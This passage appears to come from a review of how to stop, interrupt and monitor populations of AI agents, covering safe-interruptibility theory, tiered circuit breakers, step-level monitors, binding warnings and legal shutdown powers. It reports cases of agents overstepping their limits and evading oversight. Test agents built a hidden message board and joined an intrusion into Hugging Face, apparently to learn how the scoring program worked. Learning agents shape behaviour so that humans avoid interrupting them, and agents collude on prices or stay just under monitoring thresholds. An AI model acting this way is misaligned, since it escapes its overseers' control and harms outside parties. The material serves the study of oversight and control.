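The frontier of a resource reaches $e(T)$ only after every lower-numbered transaction that used the resource has become final or been undone. Under this rule, no agent's work becomes final while it depends on work that might still be undone, which limits the domino effect.

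The rule also makes agents depend on one another's progress. Suppose transactions 5 and 6 involve the same booking. If the agent running transaction 5 halts without finishing or undoing it, transaction 6 has to wait, possibly forever. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that a crash stalls the frontier. Stopping an agent safely therefore includes closing its open transactions so the agents waiting on it can continue.

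An agent cannot always hold its actions back until the end of a task, because it may need an answer from a supplier before then. The five-plane architecture requires explicit authorization in advance for actions that nobody can compensate. These systems also cannot control requests already in transit. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that restoring the agent's own state cannot show that a request to an outside service has ended.

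### Interrupting one agent changes what others learn

Stops during training can also affect what an agent learns. A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, and interruptions change the rewards it gets, so it may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not keep it from learning the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

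*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that this is not enough when several agents learn together. In its example, two self-driving cars travel on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn rewards for arriving quickly and lose a little for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which keeps Adam from using his brake even though it still works.

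Their definition of safe interruptibility for a group has two parts. Despite interruptions, agents must keep trying every action in every situation. Interruptions must also not change what an agent learns from a given step:

$$P(Q_{t+1}\mid Q_t, s_t, a_t, \theta) = P(Q_{t+1}\mid Q_t, s_t, a_t).$$

Here $Q_t$ stands for the values the agents currently assign to their actions, $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the action, and $\theta$ is the probability that an interruption takes effect.

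Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet this condition with Q-learning, a standard method, because they can link a poor result to what the interrupted agent did. Some other methods fail even with these observations, because they learn from the agent's next action, which an interruption may have forced.

Agents that observe only their own actions do not meet the condition. Suppose agents A and B play a game in which they earn a point when they choose the same number, 0 or 1. Interruptions force A to choose 0 and B to choose 1. B prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time. Without interruptions, A earns a point in 10% of the cases where it chooses 0. If interruptions take effect 90% of the time, this falls to 1%. A cannot see B's choices, so it learns a lower value for 0 even though the game has not changed.

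The remedy is to tell all agents after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to have them ignore the steps in which one was. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this restores the condition, as long as the interruption does not depend on how the step turns out. For example, if operators interrupted only the steps that led to one particular place, the agents would ignore all those steps and learn that the place was unreachable.

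The remedy leaves large groups with few steps to learn from. If each agent is independently interrupted in 5% of steps, ten agents can learn from 60% of the steps, but 50 agents can learn from only 8%. Agents must also explore for a long time. Under one of the proposed schedules, ten agents that begin by choosing entirely at random would still choose at random about a quarter of the time after a million visits to the same situation. The researchers designed this schedule for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect that agents could usually explore less.

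The proofs cover agents that keep their values in a table and can observe the whole situation. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks, which underlie today's AI models, to future work, and no published study appears to have tested their conditions on current models. Recent experiments instead measure how well models handle interruptions. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users added, revised or withdrew instructions during web tasks, and even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that interrupted models sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence. Neither study tested whether agents trained together learn to make interruptions less likely, as Bob's car did.

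## Who should stop a population of AI agents, when, and how much of it?

To stop one misbehaving AI agent, an operator needs evidence about that agent and control over it. In a population, the evidence may be scattered across thousands of messages, and several companies may each control only part of the system. Halting too few agents lets the harm continue, but halting too many interrupts useful work and leaves other agents waiting.

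### What one agent's record leaves out

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. Perez recounts that the agents found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not change. They set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They also reached the open internet, and 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked.

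A monitor that read each agent's record separately might have found forbidden actions in many of them, but it would have had to compare the records to discover that hundreds of agents were cooperating. Knowing about the cooperation matters when choosing what to stop, because cutting the shared channel could have ended the cooperation before anyone had identified every agent involved.

Sometimes agents collude even though no single record contains anything forbidden. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) cites market simulations in which agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Each agent responded only to the prices it saw. Pricing programs can learn to coordinate without sending messages, so a monitor that read every message could still miss this. It would have to compare prices across the market. *Multi-Agent Risks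 from Advanced AI*, a report which that paper builds on, classes this behavior as collusion and lists miscoordination and conflict as separate categories.

Bisconti and colleagues propose measures for whole groups, including the share of agents that have adopted a risky behaviour and the time an error takes to reach half the agents. That time depends heavily on which agents communicate with each other. Suppose one of 1,000 agents picks up a false fact, and in each round every agent that has it passes it to one new agent. Half the agents have it after nine rounds. If each agent can pass it only to the next agent in a chain, this takes 499 rounds. If a monitor needs five rounds to raise an alarm, 32 agents would be affected by then in the first case and six in the second. However, sparse connections also slow the spread of corrections. The paper is conceptual and does not test these measures.

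### Circuit breakers in tiers

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose circuit breakers that respond to measurements of this kind. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, consider the possibility that human-level general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialized agents rather than in one system. They would have the agents trade services in a controlled market with monitored links to the outside world. Any of the following could trip a breaker:

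- a rapid rise in the number of transactions between agents
- one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources
- an unusual rate at which agents create new tools
- other signs of volatility or system-wide risk

At the lowest tier, the market would raise transaction fees or limit how often particular agents, or agents in one part of the market, may send requests. At the highest, it would pause all non-essential activity. Separate controls would deal with sudden jumps in capability, for example by quarantining agents, capping their resources or disabling tools that let them modify themselves.

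A halt would automatically trigger an analysis of the anomaly. Full operation could resume only after the analysis had classified it and, if necessary, operators had contained it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose these measures without giving threshold values or reporting tests, and they write that many of them still have to be developed in practice.

A calculation shows when the lowest tier could be enough. Suppose each request between agents leads to 1.2 further requests on average. A burst of 100 requests then grows to about 3,800 per round after 20 rounds. If a rate limit blocks a quarter of all requests, each one leads to only 0.9 more, and the burst shrinks to about 12 per round. If the limit blocks only a tenth, each request leads to 1.08 more, and the burst still grows to about 470. The limit therefore has to block more than one request in six to shrink the burst. Blocking fewer only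 slows the growth, and it would slow it less if agents kept retrying blocked requests.

A full pause would end the burst, but operators would first have to decide which activity is essential. An agent that orders medicines for a hospital might depend on a translation agent that nobody has listed as essential. Pausing the translator would also stop the orders, so the list has to include everything that essential agents rely on.

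Agents may also learn to stay just below a known threshold, for instance by spreading out their transactions. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want thresholds that change and that the agents do not know, much as companies do not know exactly what a financial auditor will check. Secrecy might also reduce the rush to act before a halt, which regulators blamed for the failure of China's stock market circuit breaker. But secrecy makes halts harder to prepare for, and most methods for keeping aircraft and robots apart depend on each machine being able to predict what the others will do. Operators could publish what happens at each tier and keep only the trigger values secret.

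The restart rule could also become a bottleneck. If many small halts occur at once, each waits for analysis, as San Francisco's robotaxis waited for remote assistants. The proposal sets no time limit and does not specify what happens if nobody can classify an anomaly.

### Finding an error while the agents are still working

Monitors often have to judge a task before it is finished. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to monitor teams of AI agents this way in *AgentForesight*. After every step, the model reads the team's record so far and either lets the work continue or raises an alarm that names the step and agent at fault. Its target is the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correction could still have led to success.

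The researchers collected about 2,300 records of teams of agents working on mathematics, programming and research tasks. For the successful examples, they kept only runs without invalid tool calls or steps that strayed from the goal. They created some failures by inserting an error into a good run and letting the agents continue. Other failures occurred naturally, and several language models had to agree on where each of those runs had gone wrong.

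They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, in two stages. The first used pairs of records that were identical except that one also included the decisive error. The model had to answer "continue" to the shorter record and raise an alarm on the longer one. In the second, they rewarded it for identifying the right step and agent.

On held-out test runs, the trained monitor identified the exact step of the error in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the larger models in the comparison, identified the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had not received the special training, and most models in the comparison were small, fast or older, so a stronger model might do better.

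The difference in false alarms matters more than the difference in accuracy. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks a day, 5% of them fail, and a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm. The trained monitor would raise about 230 false alarms a day, which would take 38 hours to check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise about 4,100, which would take 684 hours.

Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem if each alarm stops too much. If a project has 20 runs and any alarm halts all of them, a false alarm rate of 2.4% per run would stop about 38% of flawless projects, assuming the errors are independent. It is therefore better for such an alarm to pause only the affected run, unless other evidence points to a wider problem.

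The monitor was weakest on research tasks. In one of them, a search agent returned the town of Horwich when the correct answer was Bolton, and the managing agent accepted it. The error occurred at step 3. The trained monitor identified the right agent but placed the error at step 5. Gemini 3 Flash attributed the error to the manager's plan at step 2, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged no error.

Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so their alarms never stopped any agents. The results do not show whether a team would recover after an alarm, or what the other agents would do if one were missing. The method also looks for one error by one agent, and there may be no such error when agents settle on high prices by responding to one another.

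### An alarm that stops nothing

A warning is useful only if it leads to action. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, examined five widely used software frameworks in which agents can check their own plans. In all five, if the check found a danger, the software recorded the warning and carried out the plan anyway.

Wang planted a harmful step in the plans of test agents and varied only whether warnings were advisory or binding, meaning that they halted the agent. With five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the harmful step succeeded in 26% to 58% of runs with advisory warnings and in at most 2% with binding ones. In a larger pool that included openly available models, the rate was 48.3% with advisory warnings and 10.8% with binding ones. With binding warnings, four of the five commercial models each wrongly stopped one of 50 harmless tasks,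 and the fifth stopped none.

If $p_d$ is the chance that the check detects the harmful step and $p_e$ the chance that a warning leads to a halt, the step gets past both with probability

$$1 - p_d\,p_e.$$

When $p_e$ is zero, better detection makes no difference. Wang treats this expression as the lowest possible rate of harm, but the measured rates are well below it. With a detection rate of about 71%, the expression gives 100% for advisory warnings and 29% for binding ones. The measured rates are probably lower because many harmful steps fail even when nobody stops them. If only 48.3% of unstopped harmful steps succeed, binding warnings should reduce harm to about 14%, close to the measured 10.8%.

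Some warnings were too vague or badly formatted for the software to interpret. In a larger test with 200 tasks, this left Grok-4.3 with a harm rate of 32% even when warnings were binding.

In the paper's subtitle, Wang attributes the failures in Emergence World, a simulation in which groups of AI agents ran unsupervised, to the lack of a link between warning and halt. With no outside attacker, the groups fell into crime, starvation or enforced conformity. Wang's experiments do not support this broad claim, because they tested single agents that checked their own plans, not groups. Wang also describes one group as paralysed by inconclusive checks and another as suppressing dissent. A binding halt would not have helped the first group, and it might have made the second worse if the majority controlled it.

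### One supervisor or many?

A central supervisor can detect conflicts that neither side can see alone. Suppose a buyer's supervisor pauses payments until some goods arrive, while the supplier's supervisor pauses deliveries until the payment arrives. Each decision is cautious, but together they create a deadlock. A central supervisor could see both pauses and release one.

But agents may interact far more often than any human team can review. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that groups of agents could overload or manipulate the people who oversee them. They also worry that whoever gains control of a central breaker could disable it or use it against others, for example to halt a competitor's agents.

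Supporters of central oversight can answer that automatic tools would handle routine anomalies, so people would review only those that caused a halt. Central oversight can also have more than one overseer. Tomašev and colleagues call for several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene, which would make capture harder. However, those bodies would have to agree on when to act, or accept that any one of them could stop the market.

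Local supervisors each watch a few agents, so they can react quickly, and a faulty one affects only those agents. But adding more supervisors provides less extra protection if they share the same weaknesses. Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervisors built on models similar to those of the agents they watch may inherit the same biases or reinforce one another's mistakes.

Suppose three supervisors check the same action, and each misses 10% of harmful ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss one harmful action in 1,000. If half of each supervisor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three miss about one in 20. A fourth supervisor with the same blind spot would hardly help.

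Some evidence suggests that models share blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In Wang's tests, having a different model check the plan was the weakest of four defences. Wang attributes this to the models' similar safety training, but the comparison involved few models and other explanations are possible.

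Defenders of local oversight can reply that supervisors need not all be language models. A payment gateway that adds up spending does not share a language model's blind spots. Bisconti and colleagues likewise recommend different kinds of evidence, several independent ways of observing the agents, and a clear division of authority among supervisors. When several models vote on a decision, Reid and colleagues advise having each model answer before it sees the others' answers, so that the models do not just follow the first.

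The two approaches are easier to combine if the authority needed depends on how much a halt would stop. A local supervisor could pause its own agents immediately, since a mistaken pause would do little harm. A halt across many groups would need evidence from several sources and approval from a body that can see the whole system. Older industries divide authority in similar ways. Perez writes that a train passenger may raise an alarm, but drivers and controllers assess it and coordinate the stop with other trains. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend shutting down a unit, and the qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

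The weak point of this arrangement is speed. An error that reaches half the agents in nine rounds may reach all of them before the central body decides. An automatic rate limit could slow the spread until then, and it does less damage than a complete halt if the alarm is false.

### Who may order a stop across several companies?

A company that runs every agent in a system can stop them all. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from agents of several organizations that operate under agreed rules, and from agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. A company may not notice when it no longer runs every agent. If it builds a sales agent for human customers and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the company can stop only its own agent.

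Even a single agent usually depends on several companies. Perez lists six places where someone could halt it, each with its own limits.

| Place | Who usually controls it | Limit of a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| The agent's access to tools | Company that deploys the agent | The agent's program may retry or find another route |
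| The server running the agent's program | Deploying company or cloud operator | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Current export rules cover buying chips, not operating them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Outside effects remain, and records may be lost |

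Only seven of the 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI that Perez examined contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those provide for stopping a system in operation. None provides for a halt at several of these places at once.

Under the EU AI Act, a company using a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Public authorities can order a system off the market, but they have no power to use the stop function the Act requires in the system. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's authorities can require a suspension after a serious incident. The United States has no such law for AI.

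On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it could comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone. It did not restore access worldwide until 1 July.

The attack on Hugging Face followed weeks later. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and four days later OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Until then, Hugging Face could defend its own systems but had no control over the agents, and OpenAI, which did, did not yet know they were responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner, which would let a victim find out whom to contact. This would help only if services refused agents without such an identity, since an agent that has escaped its test environment might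 not present one.

The person who orders a stop needs a verifiable identity too. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely copied the owner's display name.

One public authority with power over all six places could end the confusion about who decides. But Perez points out that it would need a working channel to each company and would have to choose the order of the halts and check that each one had taken effect. Dividing the power among several agencies would make this coordination harder.

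Companies also have reason to fear a poorly justified order. Anthropic argued that the June directive responded to a narrow, already known way around its safeguards, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The argument for emergency powers is that agents can do damage faster than a court or agency can gather evidence. Perez proposes creating a public emergency power over computing infrastructure and requiring companies to maintain a working way to stop agents at each point they control. Authorities and independent evaluators would have access to the evidence needed to justify a stop.

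The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model's output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after certain incidents. The bill does not cover servers, processors or power supplies, or specify the order in which to apply the measures.

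Legal authority alone would not have stopped many past incidents. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported cases of harm involving AI, and they found no stop in about 80% of them. Among cases where a stop had been possible in principle, those involving deepfakes, fraud or biased decisions mostly lacked someone with clear authority to act, while those involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means.
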